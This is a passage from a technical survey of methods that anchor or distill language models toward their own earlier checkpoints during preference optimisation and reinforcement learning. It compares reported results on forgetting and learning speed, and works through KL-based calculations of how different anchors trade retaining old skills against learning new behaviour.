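| Learned average | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

The differences are small in round 2, when the average covers only π_0 and π_1. In round 3 it covers three checkpoints, and models trained with either average as the anchor keep improving while ordinary iterative DPO declines. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 8.7-point gain from learned weights is well beyond that sampling error, but the uniform average's 4.0-point gain is borderline. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the uniform average gives most of the benefit.

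rDPO, a simpler method that corrects the DPO loss for a known rate of flipped labels, did better than uniform averaging, reaching 65.9% without merging. Its correction should be compatible with a merged anchor, but the experiments did not combine them.

Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to less label noise accumulating, and they repeated the experiment at five noise levels. The gain in the last column is the difference between the two methods in round 3. Round 1 is the same for both because the starting model is the only anchor available then.

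| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Latest, round 2 | Latest, round 3 | Learned, round 2 | Learned, round 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 3.6 |

With 50% of the labels flipped, the labels carry no information, so neither the policy nor the merging weights can learn from them. At 70%, most labels mark the worse response as better, and both methods get worse each round, though the merged anchor does so more slowly. The first row, with no flipped labels, fits the noise explanation less well. Ordinary iterative DPO improves in every round there, yet the learned average still beats it by 6.9 points. Human labels contain some errors even without flipping, but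 noise that builds up over the rounds can't be the main reason for this gain, because ordinary iterative DPO never gets worse.

Smaller steps are another possible reason. Suppose each round exactly maximises the same reward r, so that it multiplies its anchor by exp(r/β), and treat the uniform parameter average as a geometric mixture. Let s_t be the number of times this factor has accumulated in π_t. Then

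s_(t+1) = 1 + (s_0 + s_1 + … + s_t)/(t + 1)

Starting from s_0 = 0, the averaged anchor gives 1, 1.5 and 1.83 over the first three rounds, while anchoring to the latest iterate gives 1, 2 and 3. In this idealised setting, three rounds with an averaged anchor move the model less than two ordinary rounds. Ordinary iterative DPO would also reach 1.83 after round 3 if β were 64% higher, so a fair test of averaging would include an ordinary run with a β of about 0.16, instead of the 0.1 used throughout. Stopping the ordinary loop after its best round gives 61.5%, which does not close the gap.

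The evidence also comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model and from merges of at most three checkpoints. UltraRM-13B both labels the generated training pairs and supplies the "gold reward" that Fu and Xue report alongside the win rates, so the reward gains partly measure how well the model fits the preferences of the reward model that labeled its training data. The win rates don't have this problem because they come from a different model. Averaging handles random flips better than other kinds of error, so a judge with a consistent bias would be a harder test.

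### Anchors in reinforcement learning

The remaining three methods use reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses throughout training. They build on variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates an advantage for each one. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

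**EMA Policy Gradient.** Zhang and Ba replace GRPO's fixed anchor with an EMA of the policy's weights, using ρ = 0.99 and updating the average every ten iterations. This anchor retains old weights far longer than TR-DPO's soft anchor does. After 500 iterations, the base policy still makes up 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the average, and the rest comes from checkpoints throughout the run. The KL penalty is weak (β = 0.001), but they found training tended to collapse without one.

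In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to answer questions using a search engine. The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering tests.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed anchor | 31.2 |
| GRPO, EMA anchor | 34.8 |
| GRPO, EMA anchor and top-k KL (forward) | 42.3 |

The last row adds a second technique, which computes the KL penalty exactly for the most likely next tokens instead of estimating it from the one sampled token. The paper's headline gain of about 36% over GRPO includes both changes, and the anchor accounts for roughly a third of it. The anchor raised accuracy from 29.7% to 34.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only from 27.4% to 27.7% on the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA.

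The mathematics experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on 40,000 problems. Average accuracy on six tests was 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with the new method. On OlympiadBench, which consists of competition problems, accuracy was 50.8% with GRPO and 53.9% with the new method. The paper's abstract attributes the OlympiadBench gain to both techniques together, but its discussion of the experiments attributes it to the EMA anchor, so it is unclear how much the anchor contributed.

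An EMA anchor doesn't guarantee good results. WARP, an earlier method that also uses one, reached only 10.6% on the search task. Zhang and Ba blame its whole-response KL penalty, which they consider unsuited to long chains of reasoning.

**One-Way Policy Optimization.** A KL penalty can also pull the policy back toward a reference that it has already surpassed. *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* shows this with a simplified penalty. Let A be the advantage, and let δ be the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference's probability for a token, with its sign reversed if the response was wrong. A positive δ means that the policy is ahead of the reference in the direction the reward favours. The penalty then multiplies the reward's push on that token by

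1 − βδ/|A|

This factor becomes negative when δ exceeds |A|/β, which reverses the direction of the update. For |A| = 1 and β = 0.5, that happens once a correct token is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely under the policy as under the reference. At Zhang and Ba's β of 0.001, δ would have to exceed 1,000, so the problem only arises with much stronger penalties.

One-way policy optimisation (OWPO) drops the penalty and instead multiplies each token's update by exp(−δ), within fixed limits. If the reference gives a correct token a probability of 0.2, the update is half its normal size when the policy gives that token 0.4, and twice its normal size when the policy gives it 0.1. The reference affects the size of each update but never its direction, so it isn't an anchor in the strict sense.

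The main experiments used one fixed reference, the best checkpoint of an earlier training run. On three sets of competition math problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.9% with OWPO, against 45.3% for the reference and 46.4% for MOPD, which combines correctness rewards with distillation from the reference.

A separate experiment used the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B and replaced the reference after each stage with that stage's best checkpoint. Starting from a weak reference that scored 30% on the 30-problem AIME 2024, OWPO reached about 40% in four stages and MOPD about 37% in six. Both methods renewed their reference in the same way, so the comparison favours OWPO's weighting rule but doesn't measure the benefit of renewing the reference. The checkpoints were also selected using AIME 2024, which tends to inflate both methods' scores.

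*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) uses a past version differently, as a second source of answers for comparison. Its system, AnchorLoop, trains two copies of a base model, one as a curriculum agent that invents mathematics problems and the other as an executor that solves them using a Python interpreter. Nobody supplies correct answers, so AnchorLoop treats the executor's most common answer across eight attempts as correct. The previous round's executor also attempts each problem eight times, and its most common answer serves as the second comparison.

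Despite the name, AnchorLoop pushes the new executor away from the old one's answer when the two disagree. Suppose four of the current executor's attempts give the answer X, two give Y and two give Z, and the old executor's most common answer was Y. Ordinary GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to X and −1 to both Y and Z. AnchorLoop adds a historical term that scores an attempt +1 for matching only the current majority, −1 for matching only the old one and 0 otherwise, and then normalises these scores. With the paper's weight of 0.6 on this term, the advantages become about +0.94 for X, −1.30 for Y and −0.58 for Z. Training therefore pushes the model away from its former answer more than twice as hard as from another rejected answer. This helps when the new majority is right, but if the model has just forgotten the correct answer, it pushes the model away from that answer even faster.

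When the old and new majorities agree, the historical term is zero and the update only shrinks. In samples from the first round with Qwen3-4B, the majorities agreed on 73% of problems early in the executor's training and 59% late in it. The term changed how the answers were treated relative to each other, as in the example, in only 9% of cases early and 19% late.

Liao and colleagues compared AnchorLoop with Agent0, the same kind of two-agent system without the old executor. Averaged over five training runs, AnchorLoop's mean score on seven mathematics tests was 55.2 against Agent0's 52.7 with Qwen3-4B, and 63.5 against 61.0 with MiMo-7B. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.7 in every case, so the gain is well established for this setup.

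Not all of the improvement comes from using past versions. The method also rewards the curriculum agent for problems that the current executor answers more consistently than the old one. At that point in the round, the two executors have identical weights and differ only through random sampling. Adding this reward alone raised the average from 52.7 to 53.6, an improvement that can't reflect any difference between model versions. Adding the historical term alone raised the average to 54.4.

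Another test compared the renewed reference with one fixed at the base model. The two were close after the first round, but the renewed reference led by 55.2 to 53.0 after the third and 56.3 to 53.3 after the fourth. The fixed reference ended round 3 almost level with Agent0, which had no reference of this kind. The KL penalty stayed anchored to the base model throughout, so this result is about which old answers to train against and doesn't show which model to stay close to.

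### Which methods use several past versions?

| Method | Past versions in the reference | What stays fixed | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-DPO, soft | EMA over the last few steps | Preference pairs | Anchor |
| TR-DPO, hard | One recent copy | Preference pairs, and the anchor for τ steps | Anchor |
| TPMM-DPO | Every round's checkpoint | Old checkpoints, and the merged anchor for a round | Anchor |
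| EMA Policy Gradient | EMA over the whole run | Training problems | Anchor |
| OWPO | One checkpoint | Reference for a stage, or throughout | Scales the updates |
| AnchorLoop | Previous executor | Previous executor for a round, base model throughout | Source of comparison answers; the base model is the anchor |

Of the methods here, only TPMM-DPO and EMA Policy Gradient use an anchor that gives substantial weight to versions from well before the latest update. Of the two, only TPMM-DPO has been compared directly with an anchor made from the latest checkpoint alone. EMA Policy Gradient compares its EMA with a fixed base policy, so its gain might come from updating the anchor, as the gain in TR-DPO apparently did, rather than from averaging. Repeating the search experiment with an anchor that is replaced by a copy of the current policy every few hundred iterations would distinguish between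 these explanations.

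## Does learning from an earlier self preserve existing capabilities?

Most experiments on anchors tested the model on the task it had just been trained on, or on something close to it. Fu and Xue's out-of-domain prompts, for example, show that a merged anchor also helps with other kinds of request, but they don't show whether the model keeps all its earlier abilities. To find out, researchers have to train a model on one skill and test it on other skills before and after training.

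An earlier version of the model can serve as a sampler or an anchor during the new training, with the aim of retaining existing skills throughout. It can also serve as a teacher in a later stage and help the model recover skills it has lost. Nearly all measurements so far use a single earlier checkpoint, and most come from tasks with checkable answers rather than from human preferences.

### Why a model's own current responses do less damage

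Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given responses, while reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on responses it has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much the two methods make a model forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings per method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their old performance, while the fine-tuned models lost more. The gap was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated benchmarks.

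Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends toward the one nearest to the starting model. Suppose π_0 gives a correct answer P with probability 0.4, another correct answer Q with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. RL reinforces the correct answers the model already gives, raising the probability of P to 0.8 and Q to 0.2. The KL divergence from π_0 is then log 2, or 0.69. Fine-tuning on a dataset that always answers Q makes the model just as accurate, but the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and a suitably simple class of policies, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest divergence from its starting point.

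This distance, KL(π_0 ‖ π), also predicted how much a model forgot. It averages over the base policy's responses and was measured only on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic function of the distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier that could be trained to convergence, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

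The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. The researchers could therefore calculate which correct labels were closest to the base model, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the model ends up from its starting point, and that on-policy training is one way to limit that distance. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why a large shift on the new task damages other skills.

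RL also differs from fine-tuning by penalising wrong answers. To test the two differences separately, they trained on chemistry with an RL variant that reinforced only correct answers, and with SimPO, a relative of DPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect responses. The RL variant gave results similar to GRPO's, and SimPO caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the drop is the average fall on competition mathematics, two safety tests and the other two training tasks. Both are in percentage points, and a negative drop is a slight improvement.

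| Model | Trained on | Fine-tuning, gain | Fine-tuning, drop | GRPO, gain | GRPO, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

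A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the fine-tuning responses in the table, so their unfamiliar style might explain the forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned each model on its own correct responses, all written before training began. For a similar gain on the new task, these models still forgot much more than models trained with RL. But when the model wrote new responses at the start of each epoch, fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task was at least comparable to that from fine-tuning on the larger model's responses.

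This comparison is the closest to a choice between an old sampler and a recent one. Responses from the latest version protected the model's skills, but responses from π_0 did not, even though π_0 had all of those skills. A sampler that draws on the last few iterates would fall between the two, but neither paper tested one. The finding also concerns responses that the model learns to imitate. In Yin and colleagues' self-play ablation, where the sampled responses were the rejected ones, slightly old responses harmed instruction following less than fresh ones.

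The KL penalty toward π_0 seems to have mattered less than which policy generated the training data. Removing the penalty from GRPO left the tradeoff between gains on the trained task and losses in other capabilities about the same, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. But these were short runs on a single task, and a policy can move much further from π_0 over many rounds.

An averaged anchor limits that movement, as a larger β would. In the three-response example with β = 1, KL(π_0 ‖ π_3) reaches 2.35 after three rounds of exact optimisation if each round anchors to the latest iterate, and 0.94 if each anchors to the uniform geometric mixture of all the iterates so far. If forgetting increases with this divergence, averaging should reduce forgetting, but Chen and colleagues report that the relation did not always hold in their experiments.

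### What the target has to contain

Chen and colleagues picture a model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive exact results from this picture. In the simplest case, every response shows either the old behaviour or the new one, and the model already performs both perfectly. All it has to learn is s, the share of its responses that show the old behaviour. Suppose the ideal share is 0.5. Fine-tuning on new responses alone minimises

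KL(new data ‖ π) = −log(1 − s)

On-policy training toward a target that contains both behaviours minimises

KL(π ‖ target) = s log(s/0.5) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/0.5)

| Share of old behaviour, s | Loss, fine-tuning on new responses | Loss, on-policy training toward both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning pushes s, the probability on the old behaviour, to zero because the new data contain no examples of that behaviour. The on-policy loss is lowest at the ideal share. This difference depends at least as much on the target as on the direction of the KL divergence. If the target contained only the new behaviour, on-policy training would also push s to zero. Fine-tuning settles at s = λ when a share λ of its data shows the old behaviour.

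In KL-regularised alignment, the old behaviour in the target comes from the anchor, so training can preserve only what the anchor still contains. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show this for OAPL, which anchors to a frozen copy of an earlier policy. OAPL can change the proportions of the behaviours in that copy but can't bring back one that is missing.

Anchoring to a mixture of past iterates could help preserve an old behaviour. Suppose the old behaviour's share was 0.5 in π_0, 0.1 in π_1 and 0.01 in π_2, and the reward favours neither the old behaviour nor the new one. The best policy then has the same share as its anchor, which is 0.01 if the anchor is π_2, about 0.09 for a uniform geometric mixture of the three policies, and about 0.20 for a uniform arithmetic mixture.

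Old responses also help in on-policy training by keeping examples of a rare behaviour in the batch, though they don't change the best value of s. If s is 0.01, a batch of 64 responses contains no example of the old behaviour 53% of the time, and the update then resembles training on the new behaviour alone. Adding some old responses, with weights that correct for the extra copies, prevents this.

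The theory simplifies a lot by putting both behaviours in one pool of responses. A language model's old skills mostly concern different prompts from those in the new training, so the training affects these skills only through the shared weights.

### Recovering a skill from an earlier checkpoint

If a model has already lost a skill, an earlier checkpoint can serve as its teacher. On-policy distillation then works as follows:

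1. Choose prompts that call for the lost skill.
2. Let the current model write a response to each prompt.
3. Have the earlier checkpoint read the response and compute the probability it would have given each token at that point.
4. Give each token an advantage of log π_old − log π, where π_old is the earlier checkpoint and π the current model.
5. Make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

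If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the earlier checkpoint gives it 0.1, the token's advantage is log 0.2, or about −1.6. On average, each update reduces the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the current model and the earlier checkpoint. The earlier checkpoint, which acts as the teacher, only computes token probabilities for existing responses. This takes much less compute than generating them, and the method needs no reward model.

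The objective contains no reward for the new skill, so with enough training on prompts of every kind, the model would revert to its earlier self. The method therefore depends on choosing prompts that involve the old skill but not the new one.

The best-documented example is in *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines. The researchers wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. They started with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, and fine-tuned it on the documents. In some runs, they mixed in chat data made up of prompts from a public dataset and the original Qwen3-8B's responses. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using the same kind of chat prompts and no documents. The table shows accuracy in percent.

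| Training | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Most of the model's instruction-following ability was preserved before the distillation. Replacing 30% of the documents with chat responses generated by the earlier version kept IFEval at 79 instead of 45, but lowered the company knowledge score by seven points. The earlier version's responses also worked better for this than those of the larger Qwen3-32B.

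Distillation then recovered four of the six points still missing. An IFEval score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true recovery could be noticeably smaller or larger. Knowledge of the company also rose by five points, although this stage used no documents. This may be because a model that follows instructions better is also better at answering questions about what it has learned. Thinking Machines reports no result for distilling the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points, so it's unclear whether the method can restore a skill after such a large loss.

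A separate experiment suggests that recovery can be fast when the current model is close to its teacher. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B base model on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than ten steps.

### When a model's own outputs go stale

Mixing chat data with the documents during training helped preserve instruction following, but no mix kept the IFEval score at its original level. Even fine-tuning on the chat data alone lowered the score. The researchers then had Qwen3-32B answer the chat prompts and fine-tuned it on those answers, without filtering them or adding new material. Every learning rate large enough to be practical lowered its IFEval score.

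This is surprising because the data came from the model's own distribution. If the model could train on infinitely many of its own responses, the average gradient would be zero and nothing would change. Thinking Machines suggests that finite batches cause the problem. Suppose the model chooses between two words equally often, and one of them happens to appear in three of the four responses in a batch. The update then pushes the model toward that word. After many such updates, the model differs from the one that wrote the stored responses, so it is now training on the output of a different policy. A finite dataset also has its own optimum, a model that reproduces exactly those responses, which is not the model that wrote them.

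On-policy distillation avoids this. The responses always come from the current model and the teacher never changes, so if the model drifts on these prompts, the token scores push it back.

The result agrees with the experiments in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own earlier responses, although those runs also taught a new task. Both findings cast doubt on training a model to imitate a large set of responses from its past iterates. Such a set may still be better than no old data, as it was in the company-documents experiment.

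### Teachers from several training stages

A few developers have used several earlier versions as teachers. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes on-policy distillation as the last stage of post-training. The model had gone through fine-tuning, RL for reasoning and RL for general use, and each stage could erode capabilities learned in earlier ones. The final checkpoints from those stages act as teachers, and the prompts come from the corresponding teachers' training sets. The model writes only one response per prompt, instead of the group that GRPO needs, because the teachers' scores replace comparisons within the group.

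This is one of the few cases where a reference includes several past versions from different stages. Each set of prompts has its own teacher, though, so the reference isn't an arithmetic or geometric mixture. The description of the stage gives no scores from before and after it, so it doesn't show how much the teachers restored. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". It describes the stage as protection against lost skills, but labels this an interpretation.

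*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, explains in more detail why such a stage might be necessary. Its developers trained the model in one environment after another and saw different skills fluctuate at different times. RL on tasks with checkable answers often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its performance in mathematics. Training on human preferences partly reduced its ability to follow instructions. The developers added distillation from several teachers to rebalance these skills. All the teachers come from the same fine-tuned model as the student, so they share its vocabulary and can score its tokens directly.

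Distillation from earlier stages can also fail. *ACLArena* (2026) uses the policies from earlier stages as teachers, tags each prompt to select the right one, and balances the number of prompts so that no skill dominates. Training collapsed on tasks that required searching for information. The paper attributes this to KL(π ‖ π_old), which averages over the student's own responses, and argues that the reverse, KL(π_old ‖ π), encourages the student to keep more of the teacher's range. This matches a limitation of the two-behaviour theory. If the current model no longer shows the old behaviour, its responses give the teacher nothing to reinforce, so on-policy recovery works best before a skill has disappeared completely.

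*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares retaining skills with recovering them in the same set-up. A model learns logic, mathematics, code and other skills in successive stages. In some runs, it is also trained to match its previous version during each later stage, and in another it has a recovery stage afterwards. Matching the previous version gave a higher average score than plain sequential training.

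The same experiments show how a change in answer format can look like a change in skill. After the logic stage, the model put its answers in tags that the scorers for two benchmarks did not recognize. During the mathematics stage, it switched to a boxed format that they did recognize, which accounts for most of the apparent improvement in reasoning. On a third benchmark, the model appeared to forget mainly because its responses lacked an answer line in the expected form. Format changes may also have caused some of the losses in other experiments, which would help explain why brief distillation can restore a skill.

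### Storing or blending old predictions

*Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (Das, Bhattacharya and Verma, 2026) proposes FSPO, which stores probabilities in the replay buffer as well as text, because text alone can't serve as a teacher. FSPO gives the policy a correct solution as a hint and records the policy's next-token probabilities along that solution. To save space, it keeps the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position and a single total for all the others. Later versions of the policy learn to match these probabilities without the hint.

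FSPO's stored predictions take up about 5 MB, whereas the EMA teacher in SDPO, a rival method, adds about 14 GB. FSPO records the predictions at different steps, so they form a teacher made from several past versions of the policy. But those versions are recent, because an entry becomes due for renewal after four training steps. The teacher also covers only the stored solutions.

Das and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on five science and tool-use tasks, one at a time, and tested it on HumanEval, MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande and TruthfulQA. The table shows scores averaged over the five training tasks.

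| Training | All five old tests | Without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| SDPO | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| FSPO | 61.3 | 63.5 |

FSPO seems to prevent forgetting entirely only because its average combines a gain on HumanEval with small losses on the other tests. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and FSPO's score on it rose from 47.6% to between 51.8% and 58.5% after training on science. Without HumanEval, FSPO's lead over SDPO shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4, and both end more than a point below the untrained model.

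The gap between the two versions of GRPO is larger. The version that makes a single update per batch, and so always trains on fresh responses, retained over two points more. That fits the findings about on-policy data, although this version also learned slightly less of the new tasks.

The ablations scored only the trained tasks, so they don't show how much the stored predictions contributed to preserving old skills. On biology and tool use, average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 60.1% without the stored predictions, and to 56.5% when a frozen copy of the base policy replaced them as the teacher. Recent predictions therefore helped the model learn these tasks.

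*SR-OPSD* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that is a token-level geometric mixture of an EMA of the policy, typically with weight α = 0.9, and the base policy, with weight 0.1. Both receive extra help in their prompts, such as a correct solution. With Qwen3-8B, SR-OPSD's accuracy averaged 73.6% across the five kinds of task, compared with 69.2% for SDPO.

Including the base policy in the teacher had an inconsistent effect on accuracy in tests on physics questions. The change ranged from −2.8 to +6.8 points, depending on how the loss measured the difference between student and teacher. For one family of losses, the effect was positive at the first two settings, negative at the next and positive at the last. Some of this variation may be chance, because there was only one score per setting.

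Sun and colleagues did not test retention systematically. They show five selected examples, three of them from MMLU, that the model trained with the blended teacher answers correctly and the models trained without it get wrong. Selected examples can't establish how often this happens, so the method's effect on existing capabilities remains unknown.

### Averaging the weights back toward an old checkpoint

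Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2026), in *Forget About It*, use neither old data nor a teacher. Their method, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging (SFA), saves the weights θ_old at the start of a new task. At regular intervals during training, and once more at the end, it replaces the current weights θ with

α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_old

Training then continues from the averaged weights. With four merges and α = 0.84, the merges alone would halve the distance to the old checkpoint, but training moves the model away again between them. SFA therefore both helps the model retain capabilities and, at each merge, recovers a little of what it has just forgotten.

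In the main experiments, models learned mathematics first and then law. Llama 2 7B lost almost all of its mathematical accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, while SFA preserved much of it. With Qwen3 1.7B, a stronger pull toward the old checkpoint raised GSM8K accuracy from 69.9% to 73.0% but lowered law accuracy from 91.2% to 88.1%. At the strongest setting reported, the model ended 0.4 points below its original mathematics score and still gained almost 46 points in law.

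Some of this benefit comes from changing the model less. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3 with a well-chosen lower learning rate did almost as well as SFA on both subjects. But merging repeatedly, as SFA does, worked better than merging once at the end. In three matched runs with about the same mathematics score, SFA scored 1.95 points higher on law.

SFA also compares reasonably well with replaying old examples. When Qwen3 1.7B learned four text-classification tasks in a row, its final average was 78.4% with SFA and 78.8% with replay of about 10% old data, a difference within the variation between runs. Combining the two gave 79.8%. In a similar test that trained only low-rank adapters, SFA beat replay by 1.3 points at 14 billion parameters, but methods with replay could do better in smaller models.

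Lookahead, an older technique that averages toward a moving reference, scored 79.6% on the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 79.9% for SFA. The choice of checkpoint mattered more for individual skills. By default, SFA saves a new reference after each task. When Kleiman and colleagues instead kept the checkpoint saved just after the model learned to classify Amazon reviews, the model stayed better at that task but did worse on the next one, classifying questions from Yahoo Answers. Averaging toward several checkpoints might protect both skills, but SFA always uses one.

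## How does the mixture trade existing skill against new behaviour?

Anchoring a model to its old versions protects what those versions could do but slows how quickly it learns new behaviour. If the reward stays the same and every round finds the exact optimum, a short calculation gives the size of both effects.

### How far each anchor lets the policy move

Let the anchor for round t + 1 be a geometric mixture of the policies so far, with weight w_s on π_s, and write each policy as

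log π_s = log π_0 + c_s · r/β + constant

Here c_s counts how many times the factor exp(r/β) has accumulated, so c_0 = 0. The recursion given earlier for Fu and Xue's uniform average extends to any weights:

c_(t+1) = 1 + Σ_s w_s c_s

The common anchors then give:

- **Fixed base policy:** c_t = 1 in every round.
- **Latest iterate:** c_t = t.
- **Last two iterates, equally weighted:** c_t is about 2t/3. Once c grows by a steady amount d per round, the average of the last two values is d/2 below the latest one. Hence d = 1 − d/2, which makes d two thirds.
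- **All policies so far, equally weighted:** c_t = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. Here (t + 1)(c_(t+1) − 1) is the sum of c_0 to c_t, and subtracting the same equation for the round before leaves c_(t+1) = c_t + 1/(t + 1).
- **Weight α on the latest iterate and 1 − α on the base policy:** c_t = (1 − α^t)/(1 − α), which never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

Suppose a new behaviour makes up 1% of the base policy's responses and earns a reward β higher than all other responses. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and each unit of c multiplies them by e. With the latest iterate as the anchor, its odds after five rounds are e⁵/99, or about 1.5 (a 60% probability). The last column of the table gives the distance that Shenfeld and colleagues found predicts forgetting.

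| Anchor | c_5 | New behaviour after five rounds | Rounds to reach 50% | KL(π_0 ‖ π_5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 2.7% | Never | 0.01 |
| Latest iterate | 5 | 60% | 5 | 0.86 |
| Last two, equally | 3.56 | 26% | 7 | 0.26 |
| All so far, equally | 2.28 | 9% | 56 | 0.06 |
| Latest and base, α = 0.5 | 1.94 | 6.6% | Never | 0.04 |

In this setting, all five anchors move the policy along the same curve, π_0 · exp(c · r/β), and differ only in speed. Anchors that let the new behaviour grow faster therefore also take the model further from π_0. Under these assumptions, a geometric mixture offers no better trade-off between existing skill and new behaviour than a larger β does.

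Blending with the base policy also limits c. At α = 0.5, c never passes 2, so the new behaviour stays below 7% however long training continues. At α = 0.95, the limit is 20, and the new behaviour reaches 48% after five rounds. This fits what Alami and colleagues found in self-play, where their iterates barely improved with α below 0.8. The limits are only a rough guide there, because the reward shifts as the model approaches the dataset.

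Neither assumption holds in real training. A round of DPO usually starts from the latest iterate's weights and stops long before the optimum, so the anchor has less influence than the table suggests.

Rewards also change between rounds, and the anchor then affects how much of an earlier skill the model keeps, as well as how fast it learns. Suppose the judge rewards a skill in round s and neither rewards nor penalises it afterwards. With the latest iterate as the anchor, the model permanently keeps its full gain in log-odds. With a fixed base policy, it loses the whole gain in the next round. With the α blend, the gain is multiplied by α each round. With an even blend of the last two iterates, the model eventually settles at two thirds of the gain.

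With the uniform history, a skill learned in round s has its full gain in π_s and 1/(s + 1) of that gain in every later iterate. A skill from round 1 keeps half of its gain, while one from round 9 keeps a tenth. A developer who teaches skills in stages would have to keep rewarding the later ones, since this anchor preserves more of the gain from skills learned earlier.

### Returning to an old skill

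Because an arithmetic mixture never falls below w_i times its member π_i, the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_arith) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_i) + log(1/w_i)

for every policy π and every member i. If π is the old iterate π_i itself, the first term on the right is zero. With ten equally weighted iterates, going all the way back to any one of them costs at most log 10, or 2.3, times β. The bound holds for responses of any length and no matter how far the other nine have moved.

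A geometric mixture gives no such guarantee. Suppose one old iterate uses a particular method half the time on some kind of problem, and nine later ones use it once in a million responses. The table shows the KL divergence from the old iterate to each possible anchor, with a second column for the case where the later iterates use the method once in a trillion responses.

| Anchor | One in a million | One in a trillion |
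|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture of all ten | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Geometric mixture of all ten | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| Latest iterate | 6.2 | 13.1 |

The arithmetic mixture also holds back new behaviour less than the geometric one. In the earlier example, with all policies so far weighted equally, the new behaviour reaches 13% after five rounds, compared with 9% under the geometric mixture, and takes 23 rounds rather than 56 to reach 50%. An arithmetic average of unequal probabilities is higher than a geometric one, so recent policies in which the behaviour has become common do more to raise its probability under the anchor.

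A low penalty allows the model to return to an old method but doesn't make it do so. Some part of the reward must still favour that method, and the model must produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. The penalty for returning to old mistakes is just as low.

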